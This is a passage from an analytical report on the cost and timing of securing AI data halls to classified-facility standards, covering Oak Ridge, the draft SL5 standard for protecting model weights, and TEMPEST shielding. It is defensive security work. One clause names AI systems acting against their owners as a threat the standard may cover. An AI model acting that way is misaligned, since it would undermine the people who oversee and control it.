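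That leaves eight months between hiring the designers and hiring the builder, which is short for a building of this size, especially because the construction security plan needs approval in the same period. Hill and colleagues told design firms that their teams must have ICD 705 experience, and that a firm with its own experience might score better than one relying on a partner. That should reduce the number of drawings sent back, because the designers will know the rules.

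Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Business Opportunities*, a list of current contracts from late 2026, doesn't include the construction contract, though it still lists others with October issue dates. The laboratory may have already issued the contract, delayed it or dropped it. If a builder starts in March 2027 and takes 33 months, the time the NSA planned for Utah, the building will be finished around the end of 2029.

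Oak Ridge's designers can't know which racks the halls will hold when they open, let alone three years later, because new chips have been coming out so quickly.

### Changes to the building and changes to the computers

Replacing hardware can affect the building's accreditation, the system authorization, or both. Even when a SCIF closes, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires the owner to request the revocation of each one separately.

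While a SCIF is operating, its security officer must immediately tell the accrediting official about any change that affects its security. The rules don't list these changes, so the operator and the official have to agree on which ones count, preferably before anyone orders new racks. The table shows how they might treat the most common changes in a data hall.

| Change | Building's accreditation | System authorization |
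|---|---|---|
| Same type of rack in the same position | Probably nothing | Updated equipment list |
| New type of rack on existing power and water connections | Possible TEMPEST review | Review of the hardware and firmware |
| New layout inside the hall | Updated floor plan | Little, unless the network changes |
| New pipe, duct or power feed through the perimeter | Review of the plans, including TEMPEST, and of the finished work | Little, unless the new equipment is on a network |
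| Firmware update | Nothing | Review, or permission in advance |
| Unencrypted cable to another SCIF | Approved physical protection along the whole route | Review of the connection |
| Wireless sensor | Approval by the accrediting official and the TEMPEST specialist | Approval by the official responsible for the computers |

The entries for cables, wireless sensors and the TEMPEST review of renovation plans follow the published rules closely. The other entries are judgments, and a cautious official could demand more.

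Cooling equipment belongs partly to both sides. A modern pump unit contains a small computer, and its manufacturer may want to monitor it over the internet. The operator must list any building control system inside a SCIF on the fixed facility checklist, along with every outside connection that someone could use to monitor or operate it. Replacing a pump can therefore require a new review even if the pipes stay where they are.

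The accrediting official or a deputy must review a SCIF at least every five years, even if nothing has changed, and facility modifications can prompt an earlier review. The security officer also inspects it every year. According to Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, accreditations must now carry an expiration date where applicable, and a SCIF needs a new accreditation letter to operate past that date. An operator would benefit from timing a large chip refresh to coincide with a periodic review, so that one visit can cover both.

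If the accrediting official finds the security unsatisfactory and suspends the accreditation, the SCIF must close until the operator fixes the problem, and all SCI material must move to another SCIF. This would be much harder for a data hall than for an office, which can move its safes to a nearby SCIF. The data hall's operator would have to copy or carry out the entire storage system, and few other accredited sites would have enough power to run its work.

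### One refresh, step by step

Suppose an operator replaces everything in a 50-megawatt hall, half of Oak Ridge's upper figure. At Abilene's density and prices, the hall would hold about 340 racks, and its equipment would cost about $1.5 billion. (This uses the earlier assumption that $3 billion of an Abilene building's cost is equipment.)

#### Planning

The operator first shows the accrediting official and the TEMPEST specialist what will change. If the new racks need only the existing connections, this step may take little more than a meeting and some drawings. If builders have to cut through the perimeter, the work counts as a renovation and needs its own construction security plan and barriers.

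#### Inspecting the new equipment

AI racks can't be bought at random from shop shelves, as builders abroad sometimes buy wallboard. The supplier knows who ordered them and often builds them to order, so an intelligence service has time to tamper with a particular shipment.

Inspectors can check seals, weigh and X-ray parts, and compare the firmware with a trusted copy, but they are unlikely to take apart every board. If they open 34 of the 340 racks at random and always recognize tampering when they see it, they have a 10% chance of catching a single compromised rack and a 27% chance of catching at least one of three. Every rack therefore needs quick checks, and the network should prevent any one compromised rack from sending the weights anywhere.

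#### Installing the racks

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants maintenance staff to have SCI access where possible. Escorts must watch uncleared installers the whole time and keep them away from any visible classified information. Lights or signs warn regular staff that uncleared people are present. These rules are easier to follow in a data hall than in an office because the information is inside machines that the operator can switch off.

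Escorting uncleared installers costs little compared with the racks they install. If 60 installers put in ten racks a day, they need about seven weeks. With one escort for every five installers, and the earlier figure of $250,000 a year for each watcher, the escorts cost about $400,000, or less than 0.03% of the price of the racks. The harder part may be finding 12 suitable people for seven weeks.

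Installers' computerized diagnostic tools must also stay under control within the SCIF, and staff must prevent them from picking up classified data. A technician who plugs a laptop into a live rack may have to leave the laptop behind.

#### TEMPEST review and documents

A TEMPEST specialist may want to study the new racks on paper or measure them while they run. A hall that is shielded as a whole should need less of this testing and review than one that relies on shielded racks, because the hall's shielding covers any equipment inside it.

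The paperwork for the building should be fairly light. The fixed facility checklist runs to 21 pages and has a box for "Update/Page Change", so the operator can apparently replace the affected pages without starting again. The accrediting official must also approve any revised operating procedures.

#### Authorizing the computers

System authorization is likely to take the longest. Besides its AI chips, a rack has dozens of small computers in its network cards, power supplies and cooling controls, and each runs firmware that a spy could alter. Reviewers need to know what these parts are, who can update them, and whether their settings match the approved ones.

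Neither DCSA nor the intelligence agencies seem to publish how long re-authorization takes after a change, so DCSA's 64-day average for authorizing systems is the nearest guide. Re-authorizing a familiar system after a change should be faster than a first approval, but a new generation of racks may count as a new system.

#### Removing the old equipment

Removing old hardware is harder than bringing in new hardware. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center has a rule for worn-out office equipment that handled secrets, such as copiers and fax machines. Staff erase the volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and remove disks and other permanent memory for destruction. The accrediting official decides what happens to computers and storage media when a SCIF closes, and a separate directive governs storage media that enter or leave.

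If the official applied the copier rule to AI racks, the operator could save most of the racks' value. The large, fast memory beside an AI chip loses its data when the power is off. Solid-state drives keep their data, but technicians can remove and shred them. The small flash chips on the boards, which hold firmware and settings, are harder to deal with. They have little room for model weights, but someone could hide a cryptographic key or a stolen file in them. Removing them can ruin the board, and a cautious official might order the operator to shred everything.

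That decision could be worth more than all the other steps together. Assuming three-year-old racks would fetch 20% of their original price, shredding them would cost the operator $300 million in resale value. An operator that can't sell its old racks might move them to less demanding work in another accredited hall, if it has one with enough power.

Manufacturers usually want a failed part back before they replace it under warranty, but a part that has held classified data may not be allowed to leave the facility. If 2% of the equipment by value failed each year (again an assumption), buying replacements would cost $30 million annually. Server makers commonly sell a warranty option that lets customers keep failed drives. An operator could negotiate the same for whole boards, but should do so before signing the purchase contract.

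### What a re-approval costs in working life

The next table shows how much of each generation's time in the hall passes before it may do protected work, assuming the racks are fully installed and idle until then.

| Time between refreshes | One-month wait | Three-month wait | Six-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4.2% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Three years | 2.8% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Four years | 2.1% | 6.3% | 12.5% |

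One month is an optimistic estimate for racks of a familiar type. Three months matches DCSA's 90-day limit for authorizing a system. Six months could result if a three-month review of building work must finish before a three-month authorization begins.

The racks in each hall cost $1.5 billion, or about $42 million a month over three years if they have no resale value. A three-month wait costs $125 million per hall. If the racks are replaced every two years and the wait is six months, the loss is $375 million, almost twice the estimated value of Oak Ridge's construction contract.

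These figures are somewhat too high for short waits, because any new cluster needs a few weeks of testing before it can run a large job reliably, and some of the security review can happen during that time. The figures also leave out the installation itself, which stops work at ordinary data centers too.

Slow re-approval would also give operators a reason to replace chips less often. With a six-month wait, moving from a three-year to a four-year cycle reduces the share of time lost from 16.7% to 12.5%, but the hall then runs older chips for another year. A government laboratory may accept that. An AI developer whose rivals replace their chips on time might instead move its most valuable work to a less secure site, which would defeat the purpose of the secure one.

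### Ways to shorten the wait

#### Spare capacity

The simplest remedy is to build the openings before anyone needs them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows extra conduits through the perimeter for future utilities if the builder fills them with sound-absorbing material and caps them. The rule refers only to conduits, so an operator that wanted spare water pipes would need the accrediting official to agree. The NSA did something similar on a larger scale in Utah, planning infrastructure for more than twice the initial computing load.

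Oak Ridge's layout should also help, because the pumps and electrical equipment are on the floor below the halls, and crews could replace much of it without walking among the racks. How much this simplifies approval depends on where the laboratory draws the perimeter, which it hasn't published. A new pipe between the floors would need another hole in a secure floor if the perimeter surrounds each hall, but wouldn't cross the perimeter if it surrounds the whole data center.

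A hall is unlikely to run out of space for racks. A 50-megawatt hall could run about 220 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks at 227 kilowatts each, compared with 340 of the older ones. But each position needs thicker cables and a larger water supply, and oversizing these at the start is much cheaper than enlarging them later. Large pipes and capped openings add relatively little to the cost, while equipping the building with 30 megawatts of unused power and cooling would cost about $270 million at Abilene's price per watt.

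#### Pre-approved rack types

An operator can also require the computer to fit the building. In a purchase notice for another machine, Oak Ridge National Laboratory specified a 480-volt, three-phase power supply and chilled water at 42°F. A vendor whose machine needs warmer water has to provide its own coolant distribution units, which transfer heat between the building's water and the machine's. The cabinets must also remove as much heat as they give off, so that the room doesn't warm up. BidNet Direct's *High Performance Computer*, which appears to be a copy of the same notice, limits the machine to 4 megawatts and 40 feet of floor length.

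Most of that machine will use ordinary processors, and the notice doesn't describe it as classified. But the same method would suit a secure AI hall. The accrediting official and the TEMPEST specialist could agree once on limits for power, water, emissions and outside connections, and accept any rack that stayed within them.

The system authorization could work similarly if the operator received one rack early. Suppose reviewers took three months to examine it while the factory built the other 339. If the remaining racks then needed only two weeks of checks, the loss on a three-year cycle would fall from 8.3% ($125 million) to about 1.3% ($19 million).

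There should be time for this. Oak Ridge expected to take nearly eight months to choose a vendor after issuing the notice for its other computer, and delivery comes later. But one rack can't reveal every problem in a network of 340 racks, and manufacturers often change firmware between the first and last shipments, so the reviewers would also need to approve a way of handling those changes.

#### Approval hall by hall

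Oak Ridge could seek a separate accreditation for each of its two halls. A problem in one would then be less likely to close the other, and installers could work in a hall emptied of classified material. If Oak Ridge replaced the two halls' chips a year apart, at least half of the site would always be running.

This doesn't reduce the average loss. A hall that waits three months every three years still loses 8.3% of its working life. The benefit is continuity, which matters more to an intelligence agency that needs answers every day than to a developer that wants as many chips as possible for one training run.

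Separate halls also bring extra rules. Utilities for one hall shouldn't pass through the other unless the accrediting official accepts a safeguard. Unencrypted cables carrying SCI between the halls need an approved protected route, and a large training job would send an enormous amount of data along them. A protected route is probably manageable inside one building but would be more expensive across a campus, where the operator might prefer to encrypt the links.

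An operator that needs to strip a hall completely may also be able to have it re-accredited later. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows this if the SCIF has been without accreditation for less than a year and the owner has kept it under control at the Secret level. The inventory of SCIFs then records that the approval rests on the previous standards. This could be valuable if the coming revision of ICD 705's specifications is strict, since a hall that went unaccredited for longer might have to meet the new rules in full.

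#### Continuous authorization

Under continuous authorization, officials approve the operator's method of making and monitoring changes, then let the operator make routine changes without a new review each time. Firmware updates are a strong reason to use this approach, because manufacturers release security fixes far more often than operators replace racks. If each fix needed two months of review, a hall would be running software with known vulnerabilities much of the time.

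The main objection to this approach is that it relies on the operator's own monitoring. A top intelligence service would try to get its changes classed as routine, for example by compromising the manufacturer's update system. The operator could reduce the risk by first testing updates on a few isolated racks and keeping full reviews for new hardware and new outside connections.

There seems to be no public evidence on how well continuous authorization works for a large classified AI cluster, or how much time it saves in a refresh. The approach is better established for software, where teams make many small changes that they can quickly reverse, whereas replacing 340 racks is a large change that is hard to reverse.

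Oak Ridge National Laboratory treats authorization as part of an engineer's job. Its job notice *Senior HPC Engineer, Classified Computing* (2026), dated December 4, is for someone to help guide the design of future AI chips for language models and to run classified clusters. The laboratory also asks for experience with the federal authorization process. The notice doesn't mention the new facility, but an engineer with both technical and authorization experience could settle many of the reviewers' questions before the laboratory orders the racks.

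## The draft SL5 standard and its rules for AI buildings

Oak Ridge will have an accrediting official to decide how the SCIF rules apply to its data halls, but a private AI developer has no such official, and ordinary security standards offer little help with its buildings. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the most widely used standards weren't written with AI training in mind. Outside classified sites, these standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals. Developers must either treat an AI site as an ordinary data center or improvise.

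The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al., version 0.1, March 2026) is the first detailed attempt to adapt the SCIF rules to AI data centers. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, which started work in March 2025 and consults about 100 technical specialists from AI developers, data center companies and government. The security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse it.

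The task force doesn't seem to have published a later version. In an undated profile of one member, MATS, a research training program, describes the team as prototyping mock SL5 data centers with AI developers.

### What has to be inside the secure zone

The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Red Zones hold every computer with network access to protected information, which includes the weights of the most capable models and the research secrets behind them. Black Zones have no network path to that information, but they can be in the same building. "Weight Enclaves" inside the Red Zones hold the computers that work directly with the weights. The protected network has no connection to the outside world.

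A developer would therefore have to secure more than the racks that hold weights. The machines that run research experiments and the researchers' terminals also belong in a Red Zone, even if the terminals are in a city office far from the data center. Halls that serve customers would presumably have to be separate, because customers connect from outside. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed as an open question whether a company at SL5 could keep running its models for users.

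Each Weight Enclave must also fit inside a single facility. Any transfer out of it above a set bandwidth must use encrypted disks or similar media, so that a thief who got past the other defenses still couldn't send the weights out quickly. Some of the industry is moving toward training across several sites. Microsoft, for example, links data centers in different places with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together (Guo and Tomlinson, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, 2026). Under the draft, a developer would have to fit each training run into one secure site, which would need to be larger and have more power, or find a training method that needs much less communication between sites.

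### How strict the building rules are

Red Zones follow an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. The subset depends on whether the company is worried only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research ideas and AI systems that act against their owners. The draft doesn't list the rules in each subset. It cites version 1.5 of the government's specifications. The difference between that and version 1.5.1 hardly matters here, because the National Counterintelligence and Security Center seems to have changed only the chapter on space for staff from allied intelligence services.

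In several places the draft is stricter than the government's rules for a SCIF in the United States:

| | Draft SL5 standard | Government rules |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | Continuous enclosure | Continuous enclosure |
| Soundproofing | Required | Lighter where nobody holds discussions |
| Windows | None, unless safety codes require them | Discouraged |
| Radio shielding | Required | Where a TEMPEST specialist calls for it |
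| Wireless devices | None | Possible with approval |
| Entrances | Two interlocking doors, with sensors to stop people following others in | One main entrance with an approved lock |
| Guard response, open storage | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, or 15 with security in depth |
| Guard response, closed storage | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

Soundproofing may be the easiest requirement to relax in a data hall. Relaxing it would save up to $74 million on one Abilene building, based on the Corps' factors. A company could perhaps leave soundproofing out of its "applicable subset", but the draft lists it for Red Zones in general.

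One guard post per building should be enough to meet the five-minute response requirement, since a guard walking at four miles an hour covers a third of a mile in that time. The draft also requires security in depth, which would qualify a government site for the longer limit, but it doesn't mention that option.

The interlocking doors are harder to accommodate. The draft requires them at exits as well as entrances, which would include the many emergency exits of a large building. Doors that hold people between them are dangerous in a fire, so the designers would need an exception. The designers would also need to include at least one vestibule big enough for a rack and the people moving it.

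Cables that carry traffic from a Weight Enclave out of a Red Zone need a protected route, with hardened conduit and alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is stricter than the government's rule for cables between SCIFs, where encryption can remove the need for one. If a training job spans several buildings on a campus, the company would have to protect every such link or put the buildings and their links inside one perimeter.

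Computers that process the most sensitive weights go in shielded racks inside a zone that is also shielded. Each rack must block radio signals while letting out more than 100 kilowatts of heat.

Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. If this means around the clock, and one employee works 1,800 hours a year, each zone needs about ten people. At the earlier figure of $250,000 a year for a watcher, that costs about $2.4 million a year, a small sum next to a $3.9 billion building. Finding these people may be harder than paying them, because they need the highest of the task force's five levels of private vetting. Anyone else who enters, including a manufacturer's technician, needs a continuous escort with that same vetting. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so escorts would be needed often.

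The facility section has no rules of its own on who may build the site or how to monitor the builders, but the ICD 705 specifications cover both. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online prototype, includes "Distrust Construction Firms" as an optional assumption, but the catalog has no named owner, so it is weak evidence of what the task force plans.

### When the company approves its own building

The draft lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building, so the company doesn't need a government sponsor or have to queue for approval. Government approvals would add six months to the schedule of an Abilene-sized building in the fast case described earlier, and 27 months in the slow case. Assuming the company's own reviewers need three months in total, internal accreditation would save between three months and two years.

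Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer would approve the building, so the company would lose an independent judge. Idle equipment in one Abilene building costs about $50 million a month, so an officer who refused to approve a finished hall would cost their employer that much, a pressure government officials don't face. In the government's system, the site security manager writes the construction security plan and somebody else approves it, while the draft would let one person do both. The company also decides which threats to plan for, and so which rules apply. Thiergart and colleagues themselves list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

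Government oversight has weaknesses too, because DCSA completes only about a third to a half of the contractor reviews its guidance calls for. An AI developer could recover some of the lost independence by hiring outside inspectors who report to its board and letting them see inside the walls before the builders close them. The inspectors' fees would be very small compared with the cost of the building.

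Access to classified information is harder to replace. Intelligence agencies have unpublished information about foreign spies' methods, and some of it presumably bears on how to build a wall or shield a rack. A company without a sponsor generally has no right to that information, and a building it has approved itself can't legally store it. Even the draft cites a 1992 document for the basic TEMPEST standard, whose title describes laboratory tests, and links to a copy on an unofficial archive. Its link for the NSA's shielding specification also leads to an unofficial copy. Both documents may still be sound, but a developer has no easy way to learn what has changed since they were written.

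Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new legal authority, mainly to vet their staff well enough. A classified contract could also help with the building. The developer could get one small room accredited, where a few cleared employees could read threat reports, and approve the data halls itself. It would still need a sponsor, but waiting for the room's accreditation wouldn't delay the halls. However, the cleared employees couldn't share what they had read with uncleared architects.

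In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to reach SL5, with facility security among its main needs. Such a program might give developers more government help than a private standard can.

The draft also replaces government clearances with the task force's own vetting. Thiergart gave several reasons in her talk: AI companies employ many foreign citizens whom they can't replace, clearances take too long, and the strict separation of information that usually accompanies them would slow research. She admitted that her figures on foreign staff were informal. Her complaint about speed is easier to support. Contractors have recently waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, which is longer than the six months in which the task force wants a company to be able to reach SL5.

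### Why buildings come years before the decision

The task force wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to adopt it now. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the group, gives the goal as three to six months. The target of 2028 or 2029 is based on expected progress in AI. The draft's main use case is a developer close to fully automating its own research, when a rival government would have much more reason to steal the models or sabotage the work. OpenAI has announced that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

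Six months might be enough to disconnect networks, move staff and finish some of the vetting, but not to put up a building, so version 0.1 concentrates on things with long lead times. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, similarly advises its government to assess the threat from leaking signals as early as possible, because changes always cost more after the design is finished.

The next table works backward from two possible dates for having SL5 in operation, assuming the building is complete when the company decides to switch. The eight extra months in the third row are an assumption about how much the security features might slow construction.

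| | SL5 by the end of 2028 | SL5 by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Building complete, decision to switch | June 2028 | June 2029 |
| Latest start of land clearing, at Abilene's 16 months | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| Latest start, with eight extra months | June 2026 | June 2027 |
| Latest first budget request, at the NSA's five years | June 2023 | June 2024 |

A company that wants a new building ready for the earlier date must therefore clear land by the end of February 2027, even at Abilene's pace. By then, it would already need to have the site, the power and most of the design. The later date is realistic for a fast private builder. In May 2025, Thiergart thought the infrastructure work had to happen within one to two years and judged the effort about three years late. She suggested that governments could reward secure sites with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.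 An exemption could shorten the lead time.

AI developers may also have to compete for builders. Fisher counts more than ten thousand secure areas in American companies and reports that skilled labor and some materials are already expensive. If sponsors keep to the 2028 deadline for upgrading older SCIFs, defense contractors will be doing that work while AI companies are trying to build secure halls.

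A company that builds early may pay for security it never uses. By the Corps' model, the construction features alone would cost $174 million to $348 million for one Abilene building, or 4 to 9% of the building's total cost. That is a lot to spend on features the company may not need, but nine months of idle equipment in the same building would cost more.

A hall built with the right walls and shielding could still be compromised before SL5 is activated. If the company first runs it as an ordinary data center for two years, any unvetted technician who enters could plant a device. To guard against this, the company would need to control who enters from the first day of construction, or search the whole hall and its equipment during the six months. Part of the expense of operating at SL5 therefore starts long before activation.

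### AI705 and the government's draft

The task force wrote in March that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, with additions for AI data centers and AI offices. It has apparently started on these additions. An agenda from NIST (2026), the US agency for technical standards, lists a talk at a July workshop by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft. The talk's title describes AI705 as an overlay on ICD 705, meaning a set of changes to that standard, and includes both secure work areas and protection against signal leaks at frontier AI data centers.

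AI705 seems to have no public text, so outsiders can't tell whether it relaxes the rules for halls where no discussions take place, sets a shielding level or covers construction workers. Its name doesn't mean the government has adopted it, though an official from ODNI, which is responsible for ICD 705, gave the workshop's opening remarks.

NIST's SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is public but deals with a different part of the problem. It came out as a draft on July 27, 2026, with comments due by September 25, and follows the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It covers the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and storage, and its "zones" are parts of a computer system rather than physical areas. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a separate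 effort, so it contains almost nothing about construction. Private companies don't have to follow it.

That separate effort may eventually matter more for buildings. *Securing AI Data Center*, NIST's web page for the workshop, lists facility construction and physical security among the topics, and staff from the military's supercomputing program led a discussion of them. Another session introduced a framework for AI data center standards. NIST hasn't announced when it will publish rules for buildings, and a company that needs to clear land in early 2027 can't wait for them.

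### What the draft leaves open on physical security

Thiergart and colleagues give no costs, and some of their open questions would have to be settled before anyone could estimate them well. Besides the value of self-certification, they list four questions about physical security:

- Which TEMPEST category should a Red Zone fall into?
- How strongly should the racks block signals, and would less than the full NSA specification do?
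- Does a Weight Enclave need its own rack, its own room or its own building?
- How should a company isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share?

The question about racks, rooms and buildings could affect the cost the most. In the Corps' model, securing an entire Abilene building costs almost five times as much as securing 100,000 square feet of data halls inside it. The question about shared systems matters most for cooling, since a campus that had to give every zone its own cooling plant would lose much of the saving from building at scale. A developer that breaks ground before the task force answers these questions could prepare for stricter answers where doing so is cheap, for example by leaving room for separate pipes and power feeds, but it would have to guess what shielding it needs.

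## Shielding an AI data hall against electromagnetic leakage

A developer can estimate roughly what shielding an AI site would involve before anyone settles how strong the shielding must be. The estimate here is for a hypothetical 50-megawatt hall like the one in the refresh example, with about 340 racks and $1.5 billion of equipment. The hall is assumed to have 50,000 square feet of floor and a 20-foot ceiling, and to stand in a 240,000-square-foot building, about half the size of one of those at Abilene.

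### Who decides how much shielding a site needs

According to Lynch and Heup, the certified TEMPEST specialist on a government project considers the location, the amount and sensitivity of the secret information, how quickly that information loses its value, the owner's physical control of the site, and how strongly the equipment radiates. The specialist then looks for the most cost-effective protection.

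DoD forbids designers from adding shielded rooms, power filters or other potentially expensive countermeasures without the accrediting official's approval. A facility on a military base in the United States normally needs only "red/black separation", which means keeping equipment and cables that carry unencrypted secrets apart from everything else. A specialist may ask for more if the site is off base, is close to a foreign organization, or shares a wall, floor or ceiling with a non-government tenant. Most private AI campuses are off base, and a rented hall in a shared building would also have neighboring tenants.

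The Navy's blanket requirement for radio-frequency protection is an exception to this case-by-case approach. Elsewhere, an official who wants more protection than the rules call for needs a waiver, because the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires one for exceeding a standard as well as for missing it.

There may not be enough specialists for all this work. A consultant at Adamo Security reports communicating directly with only one over hundreds of SCIF projects. A private developer without a government sponsor has no specialist, so it would have to apply the same reasoning itself.

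### What distance is worth

Engineers measure a shield's attenuation, or how much it weakens a signal, in decibels. Every 10 decibels cuts the signal's power by a factor of ten, so 20 decibels leaves a hundredth of the power, 60 leaves a millionth, and 100 leaves a ten-billionth.

Distance also weakens signals. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so keeping an eavesdropper 600 meters away instead of 20 cuts the power that reaches them by a factor of 900, or about 30 decibels. If a city building with a 20-meter margin needed a 60-decibel shield, a campus with a 600-meter margin would need a shield of only about 30 decibels. Replacing the 60-decibel shield entirely with distance would take a margin of 20 kilometers.

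Distance counts only as far as the owner controls who can be there. Under DoD's definition, the inspectable space can include car parks that the organization owns or randomly inspects every day, public roads where nobody may park, and woods or undeveloped land with restricted vehicle access. The owner of an AI campus could therefore enlarge this space by buying a neighboring field, which may cost less than better shielding.

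Distance helps much less with signals that leave along a power cable, metal pipe or copper data line, because they fade more slowly along metal than in open air. Even a remote campus may therefore need to treat every cable and pipe that crosses its perimeter.

### Foil walls and full enclosures

The cheaper of two very different kinds of shielding is a layer of foil between two sheets of wallboard, with the foil turned six to eight inches onto the floor and ceiling. This is the kind in the ICD 705 specifications, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. The specifications set no attenuation level for it, and the screws that hold the second sheet of wallboard puncture the foil.

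The stronger version is a metal box that covers all six sides of a room, with special doors, filters and treated openings. The NSA's shielding specification, NSA 94-106, requires such a box and up to 100 decibels of attenuation at 10 gigahertz. In Compliance Magazine warns that many projects cite both documents as if they were interchangeable, which can lead to large cost overruns. The article's author works for a company that sells full enclosures, but the two documents do set different technical requirements.

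NAVFAC's *TEMPEST Demountable Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026) describes an intermediate option, a box made of bolted panels. Unless the designer chooses other values, the box must provide 60 decibels of shielding against electric fields and radio waves up to 18 gigahertz. It needs only 20 decibels against magnetic fields at 10 kilohertz, because slowly changing magnetic fields are much harder to block.

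This specification is for rooms under 500 square feet, and the hypothetical hall is 100 times that size. For larger enclosures, NAVFAC tells designers to contact its engineering office before starting. A new 70-page specification for shielding fixed facilities came out the same month, according to WBDG (2026), a website that publishes military building criteria.

### Shielding the rack, the hall or the building

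The developer can put the metal box around each rack, the hall or the whole building. The table assumes racks 2.2 meters tall with two doors each, and a building with 30-foot walls. The costs use the Corps' shielding factor, which adds 70% of an ordinary office's price per square foot.

| | Each rack | The hall | The whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface to shield | 26,000 sq ft | 118,000 sq ft | 539,000 sq ft |
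| Shielded doors | 680 small ones | Every entrance and exit of the hall | Every entrance, exit and loading door |
| Added construction cost | No public figure | About $19 million | About $86 million |
| Routine repairs | Opening a rack breaks its shield | Staff can open racks freely | Staff can open racks freely |
| Replacing the racks | New or adapted cabinets, with new tests | The shield stays; new openings need tests | The shield stays; new openings need tests |

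Shielding the hall looks like the best single choice. It costs about 1.3% of the price of the equipment inside and should last through several generations of chips. Shielding the whole building costs more than four times as much, mainly because it also covers the roof and floor around equipment that may never handle secrets.

Shielding individual racks needs the least metal, but a hall with 340 racks needs 340 complete enclosures. Shielding every rack costs more than shielding the hall if a shielded cabinet costs over $56,000 more than an ordinary one. The developer might also have to buy new cabinets at each hardware refresh. Rack shielding makes more sense where only a few racks hold the most sensitive data, or as an extra layer, as in the draft SL5 standard.

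Doors need a lot of upkeep because their metal contacts wear and get dirty. NAVFAC calls for spare gaskets equal to 200% of those installed. If a developer applied that rule to racks, it would need spares for 1,360 doors. NAVFAC also requires a guarantee on door mechanisms for one year or 50,000 openings. A hall door that opens 140 times a day would reach the openings limit within a year.

Some shielded doors seal with a raised metal edge at the sill. DoD warns that these doors may not meet accessibility rules and that a temporary ramp won't fix this. The raised sill would also make it harder to roll in a rack that weighs more than a ton.

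### Power lines and data cables

An untreated cable that enters a shielded hall can carry signals out. Engineers fit power cables with filters that let through the 60-hertz current and block much higher frequencies. DoD also recommends a separate feeder for the sensitive equipment, so that the lights and air conditioning don't share its wiring.

An office needs only fairly small filters, but an AI hall draws far more current. A 50-megawatt hall would draw about 60,000 amperes in each phase at 480 volts, the three-phase supply voltage that Oak Ridge specified for another machine. Assuming each filter handles 1,000 amperes, the hall would need 180 filters across the three phases, plus 18 more to meet NAVFAC's rule of 10% spares.

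Bringing in power at 13,800 volts would cut the current to about 2,100 amperes per phase. The transformers would then have to go inside the shield, and the filters would have to withstand the higher voltage. Alternatively, DoD says that putting the battery backup system inside the perimeter may make power-line filters unnecessary. Data centers usually need backup power anyway, so this could save money if there is enough space.

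Data cables are easier to bring through the shield because they can be glass fiber, which carries light and conducts no electricity. Fiber can pass through in a narrow metal tube without a filter. A filter on a fast copper cable would block much of the data along with the leakage. DoD specifies fiber with no metal sheath or strengthening wires, since the metal could carry a signal. It also suggests using fiber for fire alarms, to link a panel inside the perimeter to the rest of the building.

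### Openings for air

A metal tube blocks radio waves that are too long to fit inside it. Engineers call such a tube a waveguide, and the lowest frequency that can travel through it is the cutoff frequency. For a round tube full of air:

Cutoff frequency = 1.841 × speed of light ÷ (π × diameter)

To block everything below 10 gigahertz, a round opening must have a diameter of less than 1.841 × 300 million ÷ (3.14 × 10 billion) = 0.0176 meters, or about 18 millimeters, roughly the width of a small coin.

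The tube must also be long enough to weaken the signal. At frequencies far below the cutoff, a signal loses about 32 decibels for every tube diameter it travels, but this loss falls to zero as the frequency approaches the cutoff. USACE's *Electromagnetic (EM) Shielding* (2004), an older military specification, therefore sets the cutoff at no less than 1.5 times the highest frequency to be blocked. For 10 gigahertz, this reduces the maximum diameter to about 12 millimeters. The tube must be at least five times as long as it is wide to reach 100 decibels of loss, or three times as long to reach 50.

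A single 12-millimeter hole is too small to ventilate a room, so builders fill large openings with metal honeycomb, in which each cell is a small waveguide. ETS-Lindgren's *EMI/RFI Waveguide Air Vents* (2026) lists cells 3/16 of an inch (about 4.8 millimeters) wide. Round cells of that width would have a cutoff frequency of about 37 gigahertz, well above NAVFAC's 18 gigahertz. The company rates the vents at 120 decibels of attenuation for electric fields but only 25 decibels for magnetic fields at 1 kilohertz.

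Honeycomb works well for ordinary ventilation but badly for cooling a whole AI hall with outside air. At the temperatures and air speeds assumed earlier for New Carlisle, a 50-megawatt hall needs about 15,000 square feet of opening for incoming air and another 15,000 for outgoing air. Covering both would take 30,000 square feet of honeycomb, but the hall's four walls total only 18,000 square feet. ETS-Lindgren also calls for fasteners no more than four inches apart, so honeycomb in four-foot squares would need about 90,000 of them. A hall that recirculates its air inside the shield and carries the heat out in water needs almost none of this honeycomb.

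### What nobody has published about liquid cooling

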